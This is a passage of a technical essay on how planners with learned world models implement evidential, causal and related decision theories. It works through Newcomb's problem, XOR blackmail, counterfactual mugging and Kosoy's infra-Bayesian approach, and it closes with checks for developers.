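The figures after ± are standard errors. They are large enough that chance could explain the difference with the true model, and perhaps the one with the learned model too. The routes show more clearly that changing the query changed the behaviour while the model stayed the same. With the learned model, the interventional planner took the left edge in all 100 runs, whereas the conditional planner strongly preferred the longer way round.

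Nothing predicts the robot in this task, so the experiment tests the removal of a confounder, not a case where EDT and CDT disagree. The conditional planner made the same kind of mistake as the agent in the forest, using probabilities that described moves chosen by reflex. In Newcomb's problem, the same do-operator would cut the link between the agent's predisposition and its action, and the planner would take both boxes.

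The method required its developers to specify the causal structure by hand, and training estimated only the probabilities. They also assumed that a survey team with better sensors could measure the heading error while collecting the data. The planner took 150 seconds for each move, even though the grid had only 12 states and 4 actions.

Cannizzaro and Kunze add that an interventional planner is not always best, because it doesn't use the information in the agent's own reflex. If the robot could notice an impulse to go up before acting on it, it could infer an 81% chance that its heading was wrong. Choosing "up" would then move it up about 21% of the time, but choosing "right" would move it up about 37% of the time, because a heading error in one direction turns "right" into "up". Rezende and colleagues' repair uses the agent's intended action in a similar way.

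### Treating a whole policy as evidence

Planners usually choose many actions in a row, and EDT then splits into two theories. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, π the policy for the remaining steps and e the next observation. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by how they predict e:

- The action-evidential agent uses P(e | h, a).
- The policy-evidential agent uses P(e | h, π), so what it would do later also counts as evidence now.
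- The causal agent uses P(e | h, do(a)).

They prove that CDT doesn't split in this way. Setting later actions from outside provides no evidence about earlier events, so P(e | h, do(π)) equals P(e | h, do(a)).

In their longer version of the parasite example, the two evidential agents choose differently. An agent can first see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes any parasite. If it stays at home, it meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if infected and 1 if healthy. As before, half of all agents are infected, 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones stroke a kitten, stroking is worth 1 and an untreated infection is worth −10.

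Both evidential agents would leave a kitten alone, since stroking is bad news. For the action-evidential agent, the chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it meets a kitten and doesn't stroke it, the chance of infection is

(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.8) = 1/21

Staying at home is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3, which is worse than going to the doctor at −4. Even before it meets a kitten, the policy-evidential agent counts its plan not to stroke one as evidence of health. It puts the chance of falling ill without meeting a kitten at 10/31, values staying at home at about −3.5 and doesn't go to the doctor. The causal agent would stroke the kitten, but it values staying at home at −4.4 and goes to the doctor.

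The policy-evidential result depends on an action that has no effect, which a developer could easily overlook. Everitt and colleagues define a policy by the histories consistent with it. In their model, an infected agent that meets no kitten still takes this empty second action, which matches the policy half the time. Conditioning on the policy therefore halves the weight of those histories. Without the empty action, the same calculation gives −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent goes to the doctor instead.

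A mechanised graph avoids the problem by giving the decision rule its own node. If 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy agents have the rule "don't stroke", an agent with that rule has a 20% chance of infection, and staying at home is worth −2. Developers of such planners should model the rule directly rather than infer it from matching actions.

Conditioning on the policy is also not enough to make an agent take one box when it can see what the boxes contain. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that can look into the opaque box before choosing, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Before looking, the policy-evidential agent values the policy "look, then take one box whatever is there" at $990,000. But once it has seen the million, it evaluates its remaining policy again and takes both boxes. Because it can foresee this, it prefers not to look. To take one box after looking,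 a planner would have to follow the rule it chose beforehand without recalculating. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about their graphs, where choosing a rule while still conditioning on the observation normally makes no difference.

Giving an agent extra options can sometimes achieve the same result as changing its decision theory. In another variant, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs because it values signing and then taking one box at $700,000 and refusing at $501,000. Both evidential agents refuse because they expect to take one box anyway.

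The number of rules that assign one action to each observation grows quickly with the number of possible observations. With two actions and 20 observations, there are more than a million rules, so a planner can compare them one by one only in small problems. The predictor also needs careful modelling. If it shows the agent a forecast of its action, the forecast can't be accurate for an agent that always does the opposite. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which is determined by the agent's rule.

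### Predicting oneself and the world together

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the agent a model of itself as well as of its surroundings. The agent holds a set of hypotheses, which they call universes, and each universe λ predicts both the agent's actions and its observations. When the planner considers an action a after history h, it first updates the weight w of every hypothesis:

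w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here λ(a | h) is how likely the action was under that hypothesis, and ρ(a | h) is the average of this likelihood over all hypotheses. The planner then predicts the next observation with the new weights.

Four universes are enough to model Newcomb's problem. The agent takes one box in two of them, where the opaque box is full (weight 0.45) or empty (0.05), and takes two boxes in the other two, where the opaque box is full (0.05) or empty (0.45). When the planner considers taking one box, it rules out the two-box universes, so the probability of a full box rises from 50% to 90%. A causal planner would skip this update and keep the probability at 50%. In this design, one line of the belief update determines whether the planner follows EDT or CDT.

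Meulemans and colleagues choose to condition on the action because this allows agents to cooperate where CDT does not, and because it suits current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions.

The main example is the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Against an exact copy, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. The method also handles partial similarity. Suppose the agent gives probability c to facing a copy, and otherwise expects an opponent whose choice is unrelated to its own. The advantage of cooperating is then c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1, so the agent cooperates if c is above one half.

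Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent's initial beliefs treat the agent and its surroundings as independent, the conditioning step has no effect, and the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one that updates only on observations. So a developer who installs this planner still relies on the prior, or on training, to link the two. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses creates this link, because a world containing several similar agents takes less code to describe than one in which every agent is different.

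Their theorems concern idealised agents, and a trained network raises further problems. The model can condition on an action only if it gives that action some probability, so actions that the agent never took in training are a problem here too. If the joint model learned from recordings of people, it would update on the planner's choice as evidence of what a person knew, which is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

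This design may not be recognisable from the search code. Meulemans and colleagues note that an ordinary agent would make the same choices if its only hypothesis about the environment were the joint model's conditional predictions. The two agents would differ in how they update their beliefs, and they would also behave differently if they used their uncertainty to decide what to explore.

### World models written as code

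All four designs depend on what the model represents, which is hard to see in a neural network. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) have a large language model write the world model as a Python program instead. The language model receives the rules of a game in words and records of a few games played at random. The program has functions for the legal moves, the next state, what each player observes, the chance events and the rewards. Conventional tree search then uses the program to choose moves. This agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in nine of the ten games tested. Four of the ten were invented for the study.

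For games with hidden information, the planner samples a hidden state before it searches, as POMCP does. The language model writes the function that does this, which usually samples a complete history that fits what the player has seen. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) requires the program's interface to include such a function.

In Newcomb's problem, a reader of the program could find the line that fills the opaque box and check whether it uses the agent's current action. If the program treated the predictor as a player who moves first, the program would fill the box before the agent chose, and the planner would take both boxes. The program could also contain an unwanted assumption about the predictor. Lehrach and colleagues assume that other players choose uniformly among their legal moves, and they check only that a sampled history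 is possible, not that its probability is correct. A predictor might then appear to fill the box half the time, however accurate it was.

Automatic tests check that the program reproduces the recorded games. When the records include the hidden states, the tests can compare those too. Lehrach and colleagues also study a stricter setting in which the learner never sees the hidden states. The tests there check that a sampled hidden history reproduces the player's own observations and actions, and that the program runs without errors. In Newcomb's problem, a program that fills the box before the choice and one that fills it afterwards could both pass. The two programs lead to opposite decisions, but only someone who read the code would notice the difference.

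A related weakness, reported in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), is that a program can predict transitions accurately in randomly played games and still be inadequate for actual play. Testing on random games would be especially likely to miss a predictor that responds to the agent's policy, because the predictor would be responding to a random policy.

### When the model has learned the wrong arrow

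The result of a do-operator depends on the arrows in the model, so a causal query doesn't guarantee the behaviour that philosophers associate with CDT. Suppose the records come from a predictor that foresees every action, including exploratory ones, with 90% accuracy. Two graphs fit the frequencies in these records equally well. In one, a hidden predisposition influences both the action and the contents of the box, and E[U | do(a)] is higher for taking two boxes. In the other, an arrow runs from the action to the contents, and E[U | do(a)] is higher for taking one box ($900,000, against $101,000 for taking two).

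The second graph matches what Kosoy expects a reinforcement learner to believe. With that graph, changing the query to do(a) makes no difference, and training still determines the choice.

Developers can set the causal arrows themselves, for example by forbidding any arrow from an action to an earlier event. This rule is easy to apply in a hand-written graph or a readable program. In a network like MuZero's, developers would first have to record the contents of the box and train the model to predict them.

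The rule alone can also make the model less accurate. If the records contain equal numbers of each choice, a graph with no link between the action and the contents predicts a full box half the time for both actions, when the true figures are 90% and 10%. Developers would see large errors that further training doesn't remove. Adding a hidden common cause, such as the agent's code and random seed, lets the model fit the records again, and the do-operator can then cut the link from that cause to the action.

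Knowing the order of events doesn't determine every arrow in the causal graph. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, a physical graph has no arrow from the agent's rule to the copy's, while FDT requires one. Data on how the copies behave can't show which graph is right, because both predict that the copies act alike. A developer who decides by hand whether to draw the arrow is choosing between CDT and FDT. This is legitimate, but someone has to make the choice knowingly.

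Imposing the physical arrows also lowers the agent's earnings. Against the 90% accurate predictor, the resulting agent averages $101,000, while an agent with the learned arrow averages $900,000. A team that selects agents by average reward would tend to discard the agent with the physically correct causal model. Later training could also undo the constraint if it can change the graph.

Checking an arrow is less intrusive than imposing one, but it requires assigning actions in a way the predictor can't foresee and recording what is in the box. For a predictor outside the developers' control, this may be impossible. Developers can still inspect the trained model by sending it both queries for a Newcomb-like decision with an accurate predictor:

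| E[U \| a] favours | E[U \| do(a)] favours | What the model probably contains |
|---|---|---|
| one box | two boxes | a common cause of the action and the contents, so the planner's query decides |
| one box | one box | an arrow from the action to the contents |
| two boxes | two boxes | no link between them, or one too weak to matter |

In the second and third cases, switching between the two queries won't change the agent's choice, however carefully the developers wrote the planner. To make the choice depend on the query, they would have to change the graph or collect different data.

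## Whether learning a model and choosing a decision theory can be separated

A planner's query can determine whether it takes one box or two only if the model contains the right arrows, which come from training or from a developer. In a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), Kosoy argues that this dependence undermines the usual way of discussing decision theory. Philosophers and AI alignment researchers, she says, assume that they can separate learning a model of the world from choosing with it. They suppose that the agent already has a model of a particular form, such as a causal graph, and debate whether it should use EDT or CDT. Kosoy objects that the form of a model is meaningless without an algorithm that learns models of that form.

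Her point applies to the arrow from the action to the contents of the opaque box, which an agent can learn from repeated play. A philosopher would call the arrow a mistake, because the contents were fixed before the agent acted. To a learning algorithm, the arrow means only that the records contain a pattern that leads it to draw one. EDT and CDT recommend the same action in a model with that arrow, so the learning algorithm has settled what the agent will do before anyone asks which theory the agent should apply.

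### Models that cover only part of the environment

Facing a predictor also makes learning harder for an agent. Bayesian learners normally spread their belief over complete models, each of which gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. Their guarantees hold only if one of those models is true. But a predictor that simulates the agent is at least as complex as the agent, so the agent can't hold a complete model of it.

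Kosoy's alternative uses incomplete models, which constrain some aspects of the environment and leave the rest open. *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage* defines a complete model as a single probability distribution and an incomplete model as a convex set of distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. For example, a model on which two bits always differ contains every distribution over the sequences 01 and 10.

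Averaging over the set would turn it back into a complete model, with a definite prediction about the part that was supposed to stay open. Instead, the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case:

max_π min_{μ ∈ Φ} E[U | π, μ]

where π is a policy, Φ is the incomplete model and μ is one of its distributions. An agent with several incomplete models can give each a prior weight and add up their worst cases. If the real environment fits one of the models, a successful learner eventually earns at least what that model guarantees. Kosoy developed this approach with Alex Appel under the name infra-Bayesianism, and explained it in an interview with Filan (2021).

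### Blackmail over many rounds

Kosoy's main example is XOR blackmail, a problem in which EDT appears to do badly. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner perfectly. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay.

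Once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that there are no termites, so EDT pays. CDT refuses because the payment can't affect the termites. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses these sums, and they give the following averages over many rounds:

| Policy | When letters arrive | Average cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | in the 99% of rounds without termites | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 |
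| Refuse | in the 1% of rounds with termites | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 |

Both policies suffer the same number of infestations. The only effect of being willing to pay is that letters arrive almost every time.

A planner like MuZero's would probably learn to pay if the blackmailer could foresee its exploratory actions too. Its search starts from the current observation, which includes the letter, so it need not consider rounds in which no letter came. In the records, paying after a letter costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. Against a blackmailer who knew only its policy, the planner would learn through exploration that paying doesn't help.

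Kosoy compares two incomplete models that an agent might hold. In the first, termites come in 1% of rounds, regardless of letters and payments. This must be the rate across all rounds, because in rounds with a letter the rate is either 0% or 100%, depending on the agent's policy. In the second, there are no termites if the agent pays. Paying does not cause the absence of termites, but no observation ever contradicts this model, because the agent never pays and then finds termites.

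The second model has no effect on the agent's behaviour because it guarantees so little. It leaves open how often letters arrive, and without a letter the agent has no opportunity to pay. In the worst case, no letter ever comes and there are termites every time. One can also add details about the letters, as in the last two rows below, which go beyond Kosoy's example:

| Model | Best guarantee per round |
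|---|---|
| Termites come in 1% of rounds, whatever the letters and payments | −$10,000, by refusing |
| There are no termites if the agent pays | −$1,000,000 |
| Letters come in 99% of rounds and paying then prevents termites, but every round without a letter has termites | −$10,990, by paying |
| Letters come in 1% of rounds, and termites come only if the agent then refuses | −$10, by paying |

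The third model fits everything an agent that always pays will see, but it still guarantees less than refusing does under the first model. The fourth fits everything an agent that always refuses will see and makes paying look very attractive. An agent that acts on the fourth model will start to pay. Letters will then arrive in 99% of rounds instead of 1%, which refutes the model almost immediately. So the agent can learn to refuse without a concept of physical causation, provided it is willing to test models that look too good.

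### Counterfactual mugging

Kosoy conceded in 2019 that incomplete models didn't solve every such problem. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays on heads gains an average of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 per round, and one that refuses gets nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $100, so both EDT and CDT refuse.

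The predictor responds to what the agent would have done in a situation that didn't occur. None of the agent's models could express this, and Kosoy thought it unclear how any agent could learn it from observation. The problem would be solved if the agent could make a binding promise before the toss, because it could then observe how the predictor responds to promises. Abram Demski, who also works on the theory of agents, worried that an agent might bind itself to something foolish before it knew much about the world. Kosoy replied that such promises would have to expire after a finite time. She also doubted that we should expect every sophisticated agent to solve this problem.

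*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* presents a later version of the theory in which the agent pays without a promise. The model's hidden state includes the policy that the predictor expects, which the model does not specify. If the agent acts against the expected policy, that course of events is impossible in the model. In an earlier version, which Kosoy described to Filan, a false prediction led to infinite utility. In both versions, a false prediction is never the worst case, so an agent that plans for the worst case plans as if the predictor is right. It therefore expects $4,950 from paying and $0 from refusing.

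The agent must also keep to this policy after it sees heads. Ordinary updating discards the tails branch, and the agent would then refuse. Infra-Bayesian updating keeps the value of the discarded branch as a constant. In the notation of Aryal and colleagues, the agent's belief consists of pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is a constant added to the expected return. On observing an event, each pair changes as follows:

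(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

Here L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and g is the return from a history. The last term is the expected return from the histories the observation rules out. After heads, it is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 for an agent expected to pay and $0 for one expected to refuse. Paying is then worth $5,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, as it was before the toss. A final rescaling doesn't change the ranking.

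Unlike Bayes' rule, this theory's formula for updating beliefs includes the return g, so the updates depend on what the agent wants. Developers therefore can't write the learning rule first and add the goals later. This dependence gives Kosoy's thesis a precise mathematical form.

The theory is still limited by a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, the outcome must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of occurring. The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem described earlier breaks this condition if the predictor is perfect. An agent expected to take both boxes on seeing the million always finds the second box empty, so the prediction is never tested. The worst-case model then allows an empty box whatever the agent's policy is, so the agent has no reason to adopt the better policy of taking only the second box when it is full. If the predictor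 sometimes fills the box by mistake, the prediction is tested, and over enough rounds that policy is again the best one.

### Steep discounting and the last encounter

Demski agreed that learning and decision theory belong together, but he doubted that rewards from repeated play are enough to teach an agent to take one box. His test case was a predictor that thinks much more slowly than the agent and learns from the agent's past choices. Kosoy expected the agent to discover that if it takes one box for long enough, the predictor will fill that box. If the predictor instead analysed the agent's source code and ignored its choices, she expected the agent to take both boxes.

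Demski then supposed that the encounters are far apart and that the agent discounts the future steeply. The immediate gain from taking two boxes then outweighs a full box next time, so the agent takes two, although it would prefer to be the kind of agent that predictably takes one. Kosoy accepted the result but denied that it was a fault, arguing that such an agent does care more about the present and would promise to take one box if it could make a promise that the predictor could see. She added that the agents she studies begin in ignorance, so they must care about the future enough to have time to learn.

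Demski wasn't satisfied, because the agent's choice conflicts with the policy it would have wanted to follow. He also imagined a case where the agent and the predictor can read each other's source code and think for a while before the first round. An agent that predictably takes one box would then get more money in that round, so steep discounting wouldn't explain why it should take two. Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor will be right the first time. If it had learned this from many other predictors, it would also have learned that taking one box makes predictors cooperate, and it would take one box here too.

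The last round raises a similar problem. An agent that takes one box only for the sake of later rounds has no reason to do so in the last. A predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty, which removes the reason to take one box in the round before, and so on back to the first. Kosoy didn't address this case separately, but her answer about the first round seems to extend to it if the predictor foresees each choice. An agent that has learned that taking one box leads to a full box doesn't need a later round as a reward. Demski accepted that learning works for a perfect predictor, whatever the discounting. The argument still applies to predictors that only extrapolate from past behaviour.

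Near the end of the exchange, Demski suggested that an agent could learn from smaller practice problems to make some decisions early, while a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning. Kosoy sketched an incomplete model that could capture this, in which the predictor cooperates if the agent cooperates and runs no demanding computations. If this model is in the agent's prior and the predictor can't be exploited, the agent should converge to cooperation. Neither of them proved this.

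Kosoy said she was genuinely unsure how to handle only one class of problems, cooperation between similar agents that each reason that the other will choose as they do. Demski wanted agents with the same algorithm to reach outcomes where no agent could do better without another doing worse. Kosoy at first thought it more reasonable to expect a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its strategy alone, but she later moved towards Demski's view. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* notes that existing results on this kind of cooperation describe agents built for specific games, and that even convergence to ordinary equilibria is hard to prove for agents that must learn about each other.

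### Tests of an infra-Bayesian agent

The planner that Aryal and colleagues tested on Newcomb's problem was the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. They report that it also found the best policy in Death in Damascus, in an asymmetric version of it, and in a coordination game. For Newcomb's problem, they compared the planner's results with the calculated optimum and discussed CDT and EDT agents only in words.

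These tests provide little support for Kosoy's thesis, because the planner had nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem. The Newcomb test follows the procedure she criticises, in which someone applies a decision rule to a finished model.

Their experiments with learning used slot machines, where nothing predicts the agent. In one, each of two arms paid 1 with some probability, 0.7 for one and 0.3 for the other, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the better arm could also cost 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for whichever kind of world was worse. It competed with two Bayesian agents that assumed a definite chance of a risky world. The greedy one chose the arm with the highest expected reward, and the other used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. When 99% of worlds were risky, the results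 were:

| Agent | Assumed chance of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |

Caution protected the infra-Bayesian agent from a badly wrong assumption, but gave it no advantage over a greedy Bayesian whose assumption was right. Regret is the shortfall against the best policy for someone who knows the true world. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian with the right assumption. The infra-Bayesian agent handles only problems with few outcomes and no changing state, so it is far from a planner that searches many steps ahead with a neural network.

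### Testable beliefs about "my action"

Jessica Taylor's subjective implication decision theory also starts from what an agent could find out. The agent has beliefs of the form "if I do this, that will follow", which observation could in principle refute, and it picks the option it believes will have the best result. It also believes that it runs on a particular computer, and that the computer therefore does whatever the agent chooses.

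Suppose a second computer has the same starting state as the agent's and receives the same inputs. The agent gets 10 if the second computer cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects. It can infer that both computers will choose the same action, so it expects 10 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. CDT would set the first computer's output and leave the second's unchanged. Taylor's agent reasons about "my action", so it doesn't need to imagine changing one computer without the other. For the same reason, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

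In counterfactual mugging, Taylor's agent refuses to pay after seeing heads, although it would have agreed to pay before the toss. Taylor acknowledges this inconsistency and suggests that a solution may require a different idea of what counts as a single agent. In XOR blackmail, the agent pays because, once it receives the letter, it believes that paying implies there are no termites.

Taylor later pointed out that if an agent can prove it won't take some action, then any claim about what would follow from that action is trivially true, including absurd ones. The agent can avoid this problem by following a rule to immediately take any action it proves it won't take.

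Kosoy and Taylor both want agents to rely on beliefs that experience could correct, but that requirement doesn't determine how an agent chooses. Their agents respond differently to the letter. Taylor's agent compares the actions available now, given that a letter has come, while Kosoy's compares what different policies guarantee over all rounds, including those without a letter.

### The case for separation

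Two planners can use the same records and still choose differently, which suggests that the choice rule has an effect of its own. Suppose developers have records of many rounds of blackmail, each labelled with the agent's policy. A planner that starts from the point where the blackmail letter has arrived calculates that paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so it pays. A planner that compares the average cost of whole policies gets $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, so it refuses.

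Changing how a fixed model is queried can have a similar effect. Cannizzaro and Kunze's robot, for example, took different routes under conditional and interventional queries. Kosoy could reply that the robot's developers drew the causal structure by hand, so nobody has shown how an agent would learn it. That is a fair objection to assuming that the agent already has such a model, but it doesn't show that the query is irrelevant once the model exists.

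In reply to Kosoy, Chris Leong made the more modest point that one can model learning and choosing as separate without believing that they are, just as one can use calculus to find the volume of a sphere without believing that space is infinitely divisible. The separation only has to work as an approximation. It should work well for an agent that has finished training, because its choices no longer change its model, and less well for one that is still learning from its choices.

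One-shot problems also suggest that learning a model and choosing a decision theory can be separated. Kosoy's argument relies on repeated rounds, in which earlier rewards shape the model and correct bad policies. An agent that faces an important predictor only once may have learned about similar predictors elsewhere, as Kosoy says it must, but no reward from this encounter will arrive in time to correct its choice. If its model contains a common cause of the action and the prediction, maximising E[U | a] will still lead to a different action from maximising E[U | do(a)], and the planner has to use one of them.

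Both sides' arguments suggest a check for planners with a learned model. For every arrow or hidden cause that a query depends on, developers should ask which training records would have produced a different one. If none would have, the arrow or hidden cause is a design decision, and they should document it as such.

Developers can then simulate repeated blackmail of the agent. Comparing average costs takes many rounds, because rare infestations account for most of the cost. Even after 20,000 rounds of each policy, the standard error of the difference would be about as large as the $990 difference. Counting letters is much quicker, since an agent that pays receives them in 99% of rounds and one that refuses receives them in 1%. If developers run both policies on the same sequence of infestations, the comparison is exact, and paying costs $1,000 more in every round without termites.
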